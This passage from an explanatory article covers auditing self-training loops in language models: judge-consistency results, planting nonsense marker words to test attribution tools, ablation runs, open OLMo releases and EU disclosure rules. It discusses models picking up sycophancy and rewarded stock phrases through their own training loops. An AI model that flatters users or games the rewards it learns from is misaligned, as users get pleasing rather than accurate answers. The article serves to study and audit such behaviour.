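| With an added penalty on divergence | 80.2, 81.0, 81.8 | 49.4, 48.4, 48.1 |
| CREAM | 80.2, 81.7, 83.4 | 49.4, 48.8, 50.5 |
| External judge | 80.2, 83.1, 82.1 | 49.4, 58.9, 59.4 |

CREAM kept the weaker Llama-2 model from collapsing, but an external judge gave far better results with that model. That judge used the correct answers to the training questions, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound.

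If every judge favours the same metaphor, their scores still agree and a consistency check misses the shared habit. The check is more useful for finding when a judge changed, because a sudden drop in consistency between two rounds shows which update altered it. CREAM averages consistency across prompts, but the scores for individual prompts could show what kind of response the judges disagree about. Measuring consistency requires only one earlier checkpoint and a second scoring of each response, so a developer could log it even without using it in training.

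### Planted markers and parallel runs

A developer can test the tracing tools by planting a known cause, as Nautiyal did with the nonsense word QZXBT. If an attribution method cannot find the rollouts that earned a bonus for such a word, the developer has little reason to trust its results on sycophancy. Planting one marker in the first round and another in the fifth would also show how long an influence lasts in a particular loop. The developer should do this in a copy of the model, so that the released model doesn't produce the markers. A nonsense word is conspicuous, so a method that traces it correctly may still miss the causes of subtler behaviour.

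Parallel runs without one component give more direct evidence. For example, the comparison of matched and ordinary samplers identified a cause that no search of the responses could have found. The amount of computation depends heavily on where the runs branch. Three runs with a component and three without it, each lasting ten rounds, take 60 rounds of generation and training. Branching from a checkpoint saved after round 8 takes 12. However, a late branch misses whatever the component did before the checkpoint, so a developer who suspects an early cause needs a longer comparison.

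Only some components justify that much compute. The judge and its instructions are good candidates because they affect every pair in a round. If removing a component in a small pilot makes no difference beyond the noise floor, the developer can use the remaining compute elsewhere.

### What open releases and disclosure rules provide

Outsiders can do little of this auditing for most commercial models. AllenAI's open OLMo releases are a partial exception. Xiao and Aranguri relied on them, as did Blank and colleagues. The most useful record for tracing the sycophancy in OLMo 3 was a label showing which model had written each response.

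These releases suit a fixed preference dataset better than a loop. A file of preference pairs doesn't include the candidates discarded before pairing. For reinforcement learning, publishing the prompts and code lets outsiders run a similar experiment, but they would need the original rollouts, scores and intermediate checkpoints to investigate the run that produced the released model.

AllenAI also offers OLMoTrace, which finds passages in a model's response that appear word for word in its training data. It could quickly locate a stock phrase in that data, although a match alone would not show that the passage caused the model to use the phrase. It would not help trace the sycophancy in OLMo 3, because the preference pairs contained no obvious examples of it.

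Legal disclosure requirements are much less detailed. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, includes a section where providers state whether they used synthetic data and which AI models generated it. For a self-training loop, naming the model family of the judge or generator would give an outside investigator a starting point. The template doesn't require individual prompts, discarded candidates, scores or the number of rounds, so a provider could complete it fully after deleting all the records needed to trace a habit.
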